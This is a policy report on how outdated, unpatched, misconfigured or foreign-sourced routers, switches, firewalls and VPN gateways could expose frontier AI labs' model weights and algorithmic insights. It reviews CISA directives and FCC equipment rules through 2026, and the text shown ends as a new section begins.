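# Legacy network infrastructure as a weak link in protecting frontier AI labs

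## What an AI lab protects and where network equipment sits

Frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, use the same kinds of routers, switches, firewalls and remote-login gateways as any large business. In most large organisations, some of this equipment is old or missing updates, and some may come from a supplier that their government distrusts. State hackers use outdated devices to enter networks, stay in them and take data, according to *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued with the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

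A foreign state might want to steal an AI lab's model weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) and its algorithmic insights (the know-how for building such models). In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) named cyber intrusions and insiders among the ways Chinese companies could obtain American models and "algorithmic secrets". Toner also cautioned against assuming that Chinese advances rest on theft alone.

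### Weights and insights

A model's weights are very large tables of numbers learned during training, and anyone who has them and enough suitable chips can run the model. *DualPath*, a 2026 paper on systems for running models, mentions training clusters that write checkpoints (saved copies of a model) of several terabytes. A checkpoint made during training often includes working data for the training run as well, so the finished weights can be much smaller, though still far bigger than the files people normally send one another.

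A lab can decide where to keep its weights because they are a definite set of files. The research organisation RAND has proposed five levels of protection for weights, and its benchmark for the second level already requires keeping them on servers and off laptops. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) reported that some researchers still had weights on their laptops, and expected labs to move them back into data centres. Even then there would be many copies, since a lab needs its weights for training, research, internal use and serving the public.

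Algorithmic insights are harder to pin down. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, define them as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The definition takes in

- what a lab does before and during training, such as a new model architecture or a better way to clean data;
- what it does to a trained model afterwards, such as tuning it on human judgements of its answers;
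- ways to run a finished model faster, more cheaply or to better effect.

It leaves out the weights themselves, raw data and anything already public. The stakes are considerable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

An insight usually exists in more than one place. A training recipe can be in code, in an internal document and in the memories of the people who wrote it, and a thief needs only one of these. Some insights are very small. Thiergart spoke of secrets that fit in a couple of lines of code, and participants in RAND's workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, the basis of today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Others are full engineering systems with tens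 of thousands of lines of code, but even those are tiny compared with a weight file.

A thief can use stolen weights immediately, while a stolen method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. Once applied, the method can improve successive generations of models. Access to the weights can also reveal part of the method used to make them.

### What the devices do

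Data crosses a network in small packets, each carrying its destination address. A *switch* connects machines within a network and passes packets between them. A *router* joins separate networks, such as an office network and the internet, and chooses the path that packets take. A *firewall* admits or blocks traffic according to a set of rules. A *virtual private network (VPN) gateway* is the organisation's end of an encrypted tunnel. For example, an employee in a hotel connects to it, proves who they are, and can then use internal systems. A *load balancer* spreads incoming requests over many servers. The term "network device" covers all of these, but not laptops or servers.

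A single product can fit more than one of these categories. Many firewalls include a VPN gateway, for instance. *Mitigation strategies for edge devices*, guidance that Australia's signals intelligence agency published in 2025 with foreign partner agencies, gives the example of a firewall with a built-in VPN that nobody uses but that still responds to connections from the internet.

Each device runs on *firmware*, the built-in software that starts and operates it. When someone finds a flaw, the manufacturer issues a *patch*, corrected software that the owner has to install. Administrators configure the device through its *management interface*, and whoever controls that interface largely controls the device.

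An *edge device* is a network device on the boundary of an organisation's network that outsiders can reach, usually over the internet. This is close to the definition in CISA's fact sheet. Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* reports that the agency's order to the federal government also counts switches and wireless access points as edge devices. Here, a switch deep inside a data centre is a network device but not an edge device. The distinction matters because most official warnings concern the edge, while a lab's weights normally sit several devices further in.

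Edge devices are a small share of the devices visible from the public internet. In a two-month Australian survey, researchers at the signals agency found 17.9 million visible devices and identified 212,000 of them, a little over 1%, as edge devices.

### Why intruders want them

An edge device has to accept connections from strangers to do its job, so an attacker anywhere can try to break into it. The executive edition of *Mitigation strategies for edge devices* describes a gateway as a system that separates "security domains", meaning zones under different rules and levels of trust, and controls what passes between them. This position makes the gateway useful to an intruder, who can loosen those rules after taking control of it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) described attackers who enter through internet-facing equipment and then use internal network devices to reach other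 systems on the network or to carry data out.

Many of these devices can also record the traffic passing through them, a function engineers need for finding faults. *M-Trends 2026*, the annual review by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, reported that spies use this function to collect sensitive data and unencrypted passwords without touching a laptop or server (Kutscher, 2026). If the traffic is properly encrypted, an attacker who controls a router can see who is communicating and how much, but not the content. A compromised VPN gateway exposes more, because the tunnel ends there and the gateway decrypts its traffic.

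Some devices store valuable credentials. *Security considerations for edge devices* (2025), Canadian guidance written with allied agencies, describes how the Chinese state group Volt Typhoon broke into an unpatched firewall and gained control of a domain administrator's account that had been improperly stored there. Such an account has power over an organisation's other accounts and machines.

Attackers are also harder to notice on network devices. Companies monitor laptops and servers with software that records what each program does and raises an alarm when something looks wrong, but network devices typically cannot run it. Kutscher adds that they have little storage, which leaves investigators with few traces to examine after a break-in. Being hard to detect is probably the advantage that matters most to a spy, who wants months of undetected access, whereas a criminal after a quick ransom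 can tolerate being found.

### Where a lab depends on them

No lab publishes a full plan of its network, but the general layout is well known from published guidance, manufacturers' reference designs and papers by companies that run large clusters of AI chips.

| Place | Network devices | What passes through | Usual owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff homes | Home router | Remote work, mostly encrypted | Employee or internet provider |
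| Offices and corporate network | Switches, routers, firewalls, VPN gateways | Code, documents, chat, logins | The lab |
| Data centre, front-end network | Routers, firewalls, load balancers, switches | Training data, checkpoints, users' requests | Whoever runs the data centre |
| Data centre, back-end network | High-speed switches | Exchanges between AI chips | Whoever runs the data centre |
| Data centre, management network | Switches | Administrators' commands to machines | Whoever runs the data centre |
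| Links between sites | Carriers' routers and optical equipment | Anything that moves between sites | Telecommunications companies, some cloud companies |

Homes and offices matter mainly for protecting insights, because people write code and discuss results there. The home router is the device a lab controls least. The Canadian guidance describes home and small-office routers as popular targets that hackers take over and leave dormant until they want to use them to attack someone else.

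Inside the data centre, engineers separate the front-end network from the back-end network. *The Life of a Token* (2026) explains that the front end connects the cluster to storage and outside services, and carries incoming datasets, checkpoints going to storage, logs and administrators' access. The back end carries the training traffic between thousands of chips working on one calculation. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) describe a Meta site with 83,000 Nvidia chips. Each chip has 800 gigabits per second of back-end capacity and 200 of front-end capacity, and the back end alone has three levels of switches.

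A back end can span several buildings. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes switches that connect the chips in a rack, then the racks in a zone, then the zones in a building, and notes that a cluster of more than 100,000 chips often needs more than one building. None of these switches needs to be exposed to the internet. To use one, an attacker would have to be inside the network already or have tampered with the switch before delivery.

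Storage often has its own network. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, part of a reference design for customers who build clusters from its machines, describes one network for computing, one for storage and two for management. NVIDIA separates storage for speed, so that storage traffic doesn't interfere with traffic between the chips, and *DualPath* gives much the same reason. The separation may also improve security, but engineers who divided a network for performance have not necessarily tested whether an intruder could cross from one part to another.

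The management networks deserve more attention than their modest speed suggests. In NVIDIA's design, the "in-band" network gives users access to the cluster and connects it to outside code repositories and data sources. The "out-of-band" network reaches the management port of every server, switch, storage unit and power unit. Many of those ports connect to a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets an administrator reconfigure a server or replace its firmware even when the server is off. In *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, NVIDIA's security researchers report finding 18 vulnerabilities in the firmware of such controllers and building nine working exploits. They warn that a compromised controller can give an attacker lasting, hidden access to a whole fleet of machines.

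The reference design separates the two management networks in software, on shared physical equipment. This is ordinary practice, so the separation is only as secure as the switches that enforce it. The design also provides for fast links from the cluster to the customer's corporate network. Any device connecting the two sits between an employee's laptop and the machines that may hold the weights.

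### Who controls the equipment

Ardestani and colleagues describe a cluster that Meta built in one of its own data centres, so one company chooses, patches and is responsible for the switches. Other leading labs rent computing capacity. As of 2026, OpenAI rents chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The documentation puts OpenAI's total at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and an estimated 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

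Anthropic's arrangements are more scattered. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* lists leases on more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips and on five data centres from Fluidstack, a specialist operator. Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports that in May 2026 Anthropic also took all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 site in Tennessee, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX also develops AI models, so a competitor runs that site. Converge Digest sorts Anthropic's suppliers into large cloud companies, independent AI data-centre operators and privately financed projects.

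How much a tenant controls depends on the contract. A lab that rents chips by the hour may never learn which switches carry its traffic, while one that leases a whole building may install its own. Renting can also improve security, since a large cloud company may well maintain its routers better than a young lab would. Thiergart remarked that most people regard Google as one of the leaders in security. But while a lab can quickly replace a failing firewall in its own office, it can only ask the owner of rented equipment to replace it, or write that requirement into the next contract.

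Whether old or untrusted equipment is a weak link depends on the device (the office VPN gateway, the switch between AI chips or the carrier's router), on whether the target is weights or insights, and on the attacker, who could be anyone from an amateur to one of the best-resourced states. Attackers also have alternatives to each route that involve no network device. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated recruiting insiders and exploiting other human weaknesses as highly feasible ways for every class of attacker to take insights, and a state that can persuade an employee to talk may not need to compromise the router.

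## What makes network equipment a legacy risk

Engineers use the word "legacy" loosely for network devices. It can mean that the manufacturer has stopped supporting a device, that the owner has not installed available patches, or that the owner has left insecure old features switched on, even on a supported, patched device. A neglected firewall can be unsupported, unpatched and insecurely configured at once. These problems are worth distinguishing because replacing a device, patching it and changing its settings are separate jobs, and an owner can do one without the others.

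### Unsupported, unpatched and misconfigured

According to the February 2026 fact sheet from CISA and its partner agencies, an edge device reaches end of support when its manufacturer stops monitoring the software and firmware for defects and stops issuing security patches and other fixes. Once monitoring stops, a flaw may come to light only when an attacker uses it. If the owner can't replace the device immediately, the agencies advise running the latest supported software on it. That fixes flaws found up to the date of the update, but not later ones.

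Manufacturers choose when to end support for a device, and the device works just as well afterward. Support for hardware and software can end on different dates, so a supported router may be running an unsupported version of its firmware.

An unpatched device is one whose manufacturer has published a fix that the owner has not installed. Updating a firewall or VPN gateway often means restarting it, which disconnects everyone using it, so administrators test the update first and wait until few people are connected. Some never install it. According to *Businesses face cybersecurity risk*, a 2020 announcement from the technology-services company NTT, many businesses don't patch their network devices, even though the updates are often free under a maintenance contract.

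Misconfigured equipment can be a risk even when it has no flaw to patch. Some older protocols (rules by which machines exchange data) for managing network devices send passwords unencrypted. Manufacturers kept them so that customers' existing tools would keep working. Cisco's *Doubling Down on Resilient Infrastructure* announces that the company, one of the largest makers of network equipment, is withdrawing methods that customers have relied on for over two decades and warning administrators when they choose insecure settings. Cisco's advice to customers lists retiring insecure features as a separate step. Decipher's *US Gov Directive Cracks Down on Unsupported Edge Devices* (2026) mentions a Russian state campaign, described by Amazon's researchers in December 2025, that targeted misconfigured edge devices for years.

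### Why age is a poor guide

CISA's background text, reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *CISA releases directive on edge device risk mitigation*, states that unsupported devices should not be anywhere on federal networks. That would include a switch with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. An outsider can't reach such a switch directly, but its flaws matter if an intruder enters the network some other way or somebody connects a compromised laptop to it. The owner is relying entirely on the switch's isolation, which tends to erode as engineers add links. In a data centre, a management switch may be one cable or one wrong setting away from the office network.

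A check for unsupported equipment would not flag a supported VPN gateway, even if an available patch had gone uninstalled for 40 days. That gateway may well be in more danger than the switch, because anyone on the internet can try to exploit the flaw. A 40-day delay is also quite normal. Cisco's *A New Operating Model for Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a sales document that draws on Verizon's annual breach report and Cisco's own threat researchers, gives the median time to patch a critical flaw as 43 days and the time from disclosure to a usable attack as hours. The second figure can't be true of every flaw, because attackers ignore many of them, but the gateway's owner doesn't know in advance which ones they will ignore.

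Now suppose that an intruder broke into the gateway on day 10 and the administrators installed the patch on day 40. A scan for missing patches finds nothing wrong, but the intruder may still have stolen passwords, a new account or an implant (malicious software placed on the device to keep access). In 2025, when hackers were exploiting flaws in two families of Cisco firewalls, CISA's emergency directive *ED 25-03* ordered federal agencies to find every such firewall, collect forensic evidence and assess whether anyone had compromised it. Agencies also had to disconnect unsupported firewalls and upgrade those they meant to keep, but they still had to check the ones they upgraded.

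FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, similarly required cloud companies to identify their public-facing firewalls in nine Cisco product series, some of them recent, and check each device for signs of compromise.

Finally, even a new, fully patched router is a legacy risk if an obsolete management protocol is still active on it. Someone who can watch the traffic can read the administrator's password and log in with it. The manufacturer has nothing to fix, since the protocol works as designed. Replacing the router won't help if the engineers copy the old settings onto the new one, as they may well do in a hurry.

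An audit by age would flag the isolated switch but pass the gateway and the router, which probably need attention sooner. This matters particularly for AI labs because much of the equipment in their newest data centres is only a few years old. A lab could have almost no unsupported devices and still have many that are unpatched or badly configured.

### How much old equipment is in use

Companies have nevertheless measured age. Cisco's Resilient Infrastructure initiative urges customers to update, reconfigure or replace old devices, and Cisco commissioned research supporting this case from the consultancy WPI Strategy. The resulting report, *Update Critical*, compared the risk from end-of-life technology in five countries and five critical sectors. It found the highest relative exposure in the UK and a much lower one in Japan. It also repeated an estimate that nearly half of the world's business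 network infrastructure was ageing or obsolete in 2020.

Neither Cisco nor WPI Strategy measured that half. Aspen Digital, a policy programme of the Aspen Institute, quotes the figure with its source, which is NTT's research of 2020. NTT drew on technology assessments of more than 1,000 clients, covering over 800,000 network devices. The results in NTT's *Is the lifecycle status of your network holding you back?* (2020) are less alarming than "nearly half" suggests:

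| Status of devices | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 86.9% | 52.1% |
| Ageing | 9.9% | 36.2% |
| Obsolete | 3.2% | 11.7% |

Only the obsolete devices are likely to meet the official definition of end of support. If so, the best available estimate is that about 12% of equipment is unsupported. That estimate is seven years old and comes from a company that sells network services. It is based on clients who had agreed to an assessment and may not be typical. The obsolete share nearly quadrupled in two years, which suggests that a change in the mix of clients explains part of the rise.

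Technology companies had the highest share of ageing and obsolete devices among the five industries NTT compared, at 59.6%. NTT says this is because they moved to the cloud early and let their own equipment grow old. Leading AI labs also rent much of their computing, and may pay less attention to the firewall in the office than to the chips in the data centre. But NTT collected its data before most of these labs had grown to any size, so the finding is only a reason to check their equipment.

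NTT's *2020 Global Network Insights Report* (2020) also counted known vulnerabilities, with an average of 19.4 for a current device, 26.8 for an ageing one and 42.2 for an obsolete one. Risk therefore rises with age, but being current does not make a device safe. Multiplying these averages by the shares in the table suggests that obsolete devices had roughly a fifth of the vulnerabilities and current devices roughly two-fifths. Unlike the owner of an obsolete device, the owner of a current one can normally get a fix.

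Attackers seem to take a particular interest in old systems. Fierce Network's *Cisco rides 'Mythos effect' as AI threats age out old gear* reports that Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, found that end-of-life systems accounted for nearly 40% of the 100 vulnerabilities that attackers targeted most in 2025. Because this is a share of vulnerabilities rather than of attacks or devices, it can't be compared directly with NTT's 12%. The other 60% or so were in systems that still had support. The same passage that Aspen Digital quotes attributes 60% of breaches in the EU in 2022 and 2023 to known flaws that victims had left unpatched even though a patch existed. If that is roughly right, unpatched equipment has been a larger problem than end-of-life equipment.

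Cisco earns money when customers replace old devices, and it markets its products to federal agencies as a way to meet CISA's rules on unsupported equipment. This commercial interest doesn't make the Talos figure wrong. Cisco concedes that there has been too little data to compare exposure across sectors and countries, or to weigh the risks of keeping old equipment against the cost of replacing it.

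### The order to remove unsupported devices

On February 5, 2026, the date of the fact sheet, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-02, a mandatory order to US federal civilian agencies. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, it also covers network hardware that contractors manage and services that they host for those agencies. It exempts military and other non-civilian systems, cloud services bought through FedRAMP, and operational technology (equipment that controls physical machinery).

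| Deadline | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| At once | Move edge devices from unsupported software or firmware to a supported version where one exists, unless the update would hinder a critical function |
| 3 months (May 2026) | Send CISA an inventory of the edge devices they have that are on its list of unsupported products |
| 12 months (February 2027) | Remove listed devices whose support has ended by February 5, 2027, and widen the inventory to all unsupported edge devices and those due to lose support within a year |
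| 18 months (August 2027) | Remove every other unsupported edge device they have identified |
| 24 months (February 2028) | Have a permanent process for finding devices that are nearing the end of support and removing them before that date |

CISA's list contains product names, version numbers and end-of-support dates, but the agency had not published it when Decipher reported on the directive. A company that wants to follow the same schedule therefore has to get the dates from manufacturers.

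A standing policy of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, already required agencies to phase out unsupported systems "as rapidly as possible". CISA evidently thought they had not done so, and described the threat of exploitation as "substantial and constant". Yet the directive leaves some unsupported devices in place until August 2027. Replacing them takes time and money, and agencies bear most of the cost. WPI Strategy reports that 80% of federal IT spending already goes to running and maintaining existing systems.

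As of early December 2026 the first two deadlines have passed, and there appear to be no public figures on how many agencies met them. CISA tracks agencies' progress with OMB but doesn't fine those that miss a deadline, according to Help Net Security. The nearest evidence concerns a different rule. *Internet of Things* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined whether 22 civilian agencies had made the inventories of networked devices that OMB wanted by September 2024. Two years after that date, 15 had established an inventory, 11 were maintaining one, and only seven had met all the requirements. The inventories cover equipment such as building systems and laboratory devices, so they are only weak evidence about firewalls. They do suggest that many agencies have trouble knowing what they own, and the rest of Directive 26-02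 depends on that step.

The directive does not bind AI labs, because they are private companies. A lab that runs a system for a civilian agency might have similar terms in its contract. Because FedRAMP services are exempt, even a large cloud company that sells to the government can fall outside the directive, although FedRAMP has its own rules. CISA and its partners only recommend that everyone else follow the directive.

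### Three days to patch

In June 2026 CISA turned to devices that do have a patch. Binding Operational Directive 26-04 updates two older directives on patching and again applies to federal civilian agencies. As Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains, an agency must ask four questions about each flaw:

- Can outsiders reach the device?
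- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, the published flaws that attackers are confirmed to have used?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the device, or only partial control?

The answers set a deadline of between three and 60 days, or in the mildest cases let the agency wait for the next major upgrade. The agency has three days if the device is exposed to the internet and attackers are already using the flaw, can automate the attack and can gain total control through it. If an exposed VPN gateway has such a flaw and the patch has waited 40 days, it is 37 days late. The same flaw on an internal switch could have a much longer deadline. An agency can also change the deadline by taking the device off the internet.

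The three-day rule comes with "forensic triage", a quick investigation of whether someone has already broken in. CISA's guidance sets deadlines that run from when the flaw enters the catalogue. Within two hours, the agency should establish whether it has to act. It should then preserve evidence, starting with data in memory that would be lost if the device lost power, and apply the patch within the first day. It should report what it found by the end of the third day. The agency preserves evidence before patching because patching and restarting the device may destroy traces of an intruder.

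*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert by lawyers at Wiley Rein, calls the timetable "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warns that people may mistake it for a schedule that every organisation should follow. It adds that agencies will often lack reliable information on whether an attack can be automated, and objects that the guidance does not address flaws that attackers exploit before CISA has catalogued them, or flaws that have no patch.

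Unsupported devices normally get no patches. If someone finds a serious flaw in an unsupported firewall, its owner cannot install a fix within three days because none exists, yet Directive 26-02 may allow the firewall to stay in use until 2027. The sensible course is to disconnect it, as CISA ordered for unsupported Cisco firewalls in 2025.

Agencies have until December 7, 2026 to adopt the new timetable, but CISA has already asked them to work faster. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, reported on a Tuesday in October that agencies had two days to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. PHP is not a network device, but the order shows how quickly CISA now thinks agencies need to act. CISA's acting director, Nick Anderson, has urged organisations outside the federal government to adopt similar practices.

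### How AI shortens the safe interval

A skilled attacker can often work out which flaw a new patch fixes by comparing the corrected software with the previous version, and then look for devices that lack the patch. Owners have only as long as this takes to install the patch safely. That time has partly depended on a shortage of people with the skill and patience for the work, and AI models that can read and analyse code reduce that shortage. Attackers can also use these models to look for flaws that nobody has reported. If they find one, they have a zero-day, a flaw they can use before the manufacturer has a fix, so owners have no chance to patch before attacks begin.

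This was part of CISA's reasoning for the three-day rule. When it announced Directive 26-04, CISA (2026) warned that AI "may further narrow" the time between the release of a patch and its exploitation. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) also reports that Amazon accused Chinese hackers of using an AI attack tool called Cairn to discover a zero-day while breaking into universities in Asia. Canadian officials described incidents in which attackers gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing it. These accounts show how fast AI-assisted intruders can now work, but neither identifies a network device as the way in. Nobody has yet separated the effect of AI on patching time from that of better-organised attackers.

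Defenders have the same kind of models, and a manufacturer that finds a flaw first can fix it before attackers exploit it. But administrators must test and install every fix. CISA linked its directive to both the growing number of flaws that AI uncovers and the speed of attacks, so owners may have more patches to install and less time for each. Cisco now offers temporary protections for supported products while customers prepare the permanent patch. It also sells an AI-assisted service that finds exposed devices and plans their replacement. The "Mythos effect" in Fierce Network's headline presumably refers to Anthropic's Claude Mythos models, and Cisco clearly benefits if customers fear them.

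The discovery of more flaws is almost entirely harmful for owners of unsupported equipment, who no longer receive patches. Manufacturers often reuse code from one generation of a product to the next, so a patch for a current firewall can reveal a weakness that its retired predecessor shares. The owner of the older model then has to disconnect it or find another way to keep attackers from reaching it.

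## Foreign-sourced equipment: ownership, manufacture and tampering

Patching a device helps only if the customer can trust its manufacturer, the factory and everyone who handles it before delivery. The worry about foreign-sourced equipment is that one of them is working for a rival state. The term is ambiguous, because people who call a device foreign-sourced may mean that

- it comes from a company that a rival state can compel;
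- it comes from a company beyond that state's reach, but from a factory abroad;
- somebody altered or counterfeited it on the way to the buyer.

### Owner, factory and courier

Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, is the usual example of a company that a rival state can compel. The Chinese government could order it to build in a backdoor (a hidden way into a device), stay quiet about a flaw or send one customer a malicious update. A company's ownership and the laws that bind it show only that this is possible. Malicious code bearing the manufacturer's genuine digital signature, or a record of the order, would be evidence that it had happened. Such records occasionally become public. In 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines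 to governments around the world, which thought they were buying from a neutral country.

A Cisco switch made in an Asian factory is a different case. Cisco designs it, signs its firmware and issues its updates. The local government has no direct power over Cisco but may have power over the factory, where a worker or subcontractor could add a component or load altered firmware. An investigator would check whether the circuit board matches the design and the firmware matches Cisco's own copy. It is hard to target a particular customer this way, since the factory may not know where each switch is going. A government could also cut off supply from factories abroad, which could delay a lab's next data centre but would not leak its weights.

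Someone who tampers with a device in transit can target a single customer's shipment, wherever the device was made. Broken seals, duplicate serial numbers or unexpected parts may reveal the tampering. Counterfeiters usually want only money. In 2024 a US court sentenced Onur Aksoy, a Florida businessman, to six and a half years in prison for selling counterfeit Cisco equipment, some of which had reached hospitals, schools and the military. When the security company F-Secure took apart two counterfeit Cisco switches in 2020, it found that the counterfeiters had bypassed the checks for genuine parts but had not added a backdoor. The owner had noticed a problem only when a software update stopped the switches working. Counterfeits like these are a legacy risk even if nobody meant to spy with them, because their owners can't count on being able to install patches.

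Intelligence services also intercept shipments. In the best-documented case, the US National Security Agency (NSA) diverted network equipment on its way to foreign targets, installed implants, repacked the boxes and sent them on, according to documents that Edward Snowden leaked. RAND's work on protecting model weights cites 2015 reporting on intercepted network devices. That year Cisco said it would ship some orders to addresses with no visible link to the real customer. An American lab probably has little to fear from the NSA, but other capable states can use the same method, most easily on their own territory, so a lab that equips a data centre abroad risks interception by the host government.

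### The Covered List and home routers

The main American list of distrusted network equipment is the Covered List. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, maintains it under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019. Congress or one of the security bodies specified in the Act, not the FCC, determines whether equipment poses an unacceptable risk to national security or to Americans' safety, and the FCC must list any that does. Listed equipment cannot receive a new FCC authorisation. Most electronic devices need one before anyone can import or sell them, as Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains.

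The FCC's list began in March 2021 with five Chinese companies. It covers all telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, but equipment from Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera only for certain uses, such as public safety and the security of government buildings. The FCC later added the Russian security company Kaspersky and the American services of four Chinese carriers. In December 2025 it began listing whole categories of products based on where they are produced, starting with drones. It added routers on March 23, 2026.

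The FCC (2026) notice adding routers reproduces the reasoning of a group of federal agencies convened by the White House. The rule applies to routers "produced in a foreign country", whatever the nationality of the company. Production includes any major stage, whether design, development, manufacturing or assembly, so a router that an American company designs in California and assembles in Vietnam counts as foreign. The router determination itself uses this broader definition, although Morrison Foerster describes a test based on the share of domestic components.

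The agencies' first reason was that dependence on foreign factories could let someone disrupt the American economy, infrastructure and defence. Their second was that attackers could use weaknesses in the routers to damage infrastructure and harm people directly. They cited as evidence three Chinese state hacking campaigns, known as Volt Typhoon, Flax Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, and a password-guessing campaign that Microsoft traced in 2024 to hacked routers from outside the United States.

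This is weak evidence that origin matters. The agencies also noted that most routers in American homes and businesses come from abroad, so most hacked routers would be foreign even if attackers ignored origin. In the Microsoft case, the attackers exploited a vulnerability, and nobody showed that the manufacturer had planted it. The determination doesn't compare how often attackers compromise foreign and domestic routers of similar age and price, which would be a better test.

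The rule on foreign routers covers only consumer-grade devices that are mainly for home use and that customers can install themselves, so it doesn't apply to a lab's enterprise routers, firewalls or data-centre switches. It blocks new models, but models authorised earlier can still be sold and used. A producer can apply to the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security for an exemption of up to 18 months, called a Conditional Approval. The producer must disclose its owners, the origin of its components and firmware, and who is responsible for software updates. It must also present a plan for manufacturing in the United States, which is more a matter of industrial policy than of security. Netgear, Adtran, Amazon and eero routers received approvals in April.

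The listing could have made existing routers less safe. Under rules from October 2025, a security update could have turned an authorised foreign router into a prohibited one, according to the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026). The FCC waived those rules so that manufacturers could keep sending patches, and the waivers now expire in 2029. Unless they are extended, some routers may lose updates because of a regulation rather than a manufacturer's decision.

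For an AI lab, the March rule matters only when employees buy new routers for their homes. They can keep using the routers they already have.

### The June import bar

In 2022 the FCC stopped authorising new Huawei and ZTE models, but importers could still bring in models it had already approved. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology* (2026), a notice of June 26, ended this by prohibiting the import and marketing of equipment added to the Covered List in 2024 or earlier, including previously authorised models. The effective date is July 16, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Import Ban Expanded by FCC*.

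The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, had told the FCC that the old models were often "functionally identical" to the banned ones. Installers of Hikvision cameras objected to the cost, and one said all of its revenue came from the brand. No commenter disputed the security concerns.

The FCC left the old authorisations in force and barred only further import and marketing, so owners can go on using equipment they already own. FDD's *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026) wrongly describes the measure as revoking those authorisations. The bar does not cover anything listed in 2025 or 2026, including the foreign home routers, and it applies to Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera equipment only for the sensitive uses. The FCC suspended the bar on one of those uses, physical surveillance of critical infrastructure, until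 it replaced a definition of "critical infrastructure" that a court had struck down. It adopted the new definition in July.

The June bar probably changes little inside a leading American lab, which is unlikely to have been buying Huawei switches. Such equipment is more likely to be in a small carrier's network or in a data centre overseas. The bar doesn't remove it from the carrier's network or apply to what a foreign operator buys in its own country.

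### Steps that reach the data centre

A rule that the FCC adopted on July 22 comes closer to covering the equipment around AI chips. The regulator will no longer authorise a device containing "logic-bearing" hardware from a listed company if it would have refused the device had that company made it. An American-branded switch with a Huawei processor would be refused. The FCC counts servers' baseboard management controllers as logic-bearing hardware. Supporters of the rule also named optical transceivers, the plug-in modules that turn electrical signals into light for fibre cables. Two of them, David Feith and Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, argued that the risks were "particularly pronounced with data centers".

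Industry groups complained that "logic-bearing hardware" was too vague for companies to know which products it covered. The FCC went ahead, but it declined to ban components from every company under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction, citing a lack of support in the comments it received. A component from an unlisted Chinese company is therefore still allowed.

This exception is important for AI clusters, which use very large numbers of optical transceivers. Lee and Cheng (2026) reported in September, in *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*, that Chinese transceivers had escaped the new curbs. This is probably because the rule depends on the Covered List, which in March named no company that specialises in transceivers. Lerman Senter's *FCC Changes Equipment Authorization Rules* (2026) gives September 8 as the component rule's effective date, while TechRadar's *The FCC has started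 to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* puts it in October. The first two devices to fall under the rule contained a Huawei subsidiary's chip, a type typically found in home security cameras and dashcams.

A ban aimed directly at data centres has been under discussion all year. In February the Trump administration shelved restrictions on selling Chinese hardware to American data centres ahead of a presidential visit to Beijing, according to Semafor's *Trump administration holds off on China tech curbs* (2026), which cites Reuters. By August officials were again considering restrictions, this time an import ban on Chinese network components for AI data centres, according to three industry officials cited in *Trump's China crackdown could target AI data center gear* (Hendel and Desrochers, 2026). Such a ban would affect a lab far more than the router rule. The lab or its landlord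 would have to find other suppliers, perhaps with higher prices and delays, and no new Chinese parts would be added to the path of the lab's training traffic. Chinese parts already in the lab's switches would stay unless the ban also required their replacement.

Two other steps affect a lab less directly. In April the FCC proposed to stop American carriers from exchanging traffic with listed companies without its approval, possibly including at data centres those companies own (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FCC Proposes Limits on Section 214 Authority*, 2026). FDD was still urging the FCC to adopt the proposal at the end of June. The proposal could change the routes a lab's data takes between sites, but not the lab's own equipment. On October 29 the FCC voted to block Chinese laboratories from testing American equipment (Neenan, *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment*, 2026).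 Authorisation tests mainly measure radio emissions, so passing one was never evidence that a device had no backdoor, whoever ran the test.

### The case for caring about origin

The argument for avoiding equipment from a rival state's companies has several premises, and some are much stronger than others.

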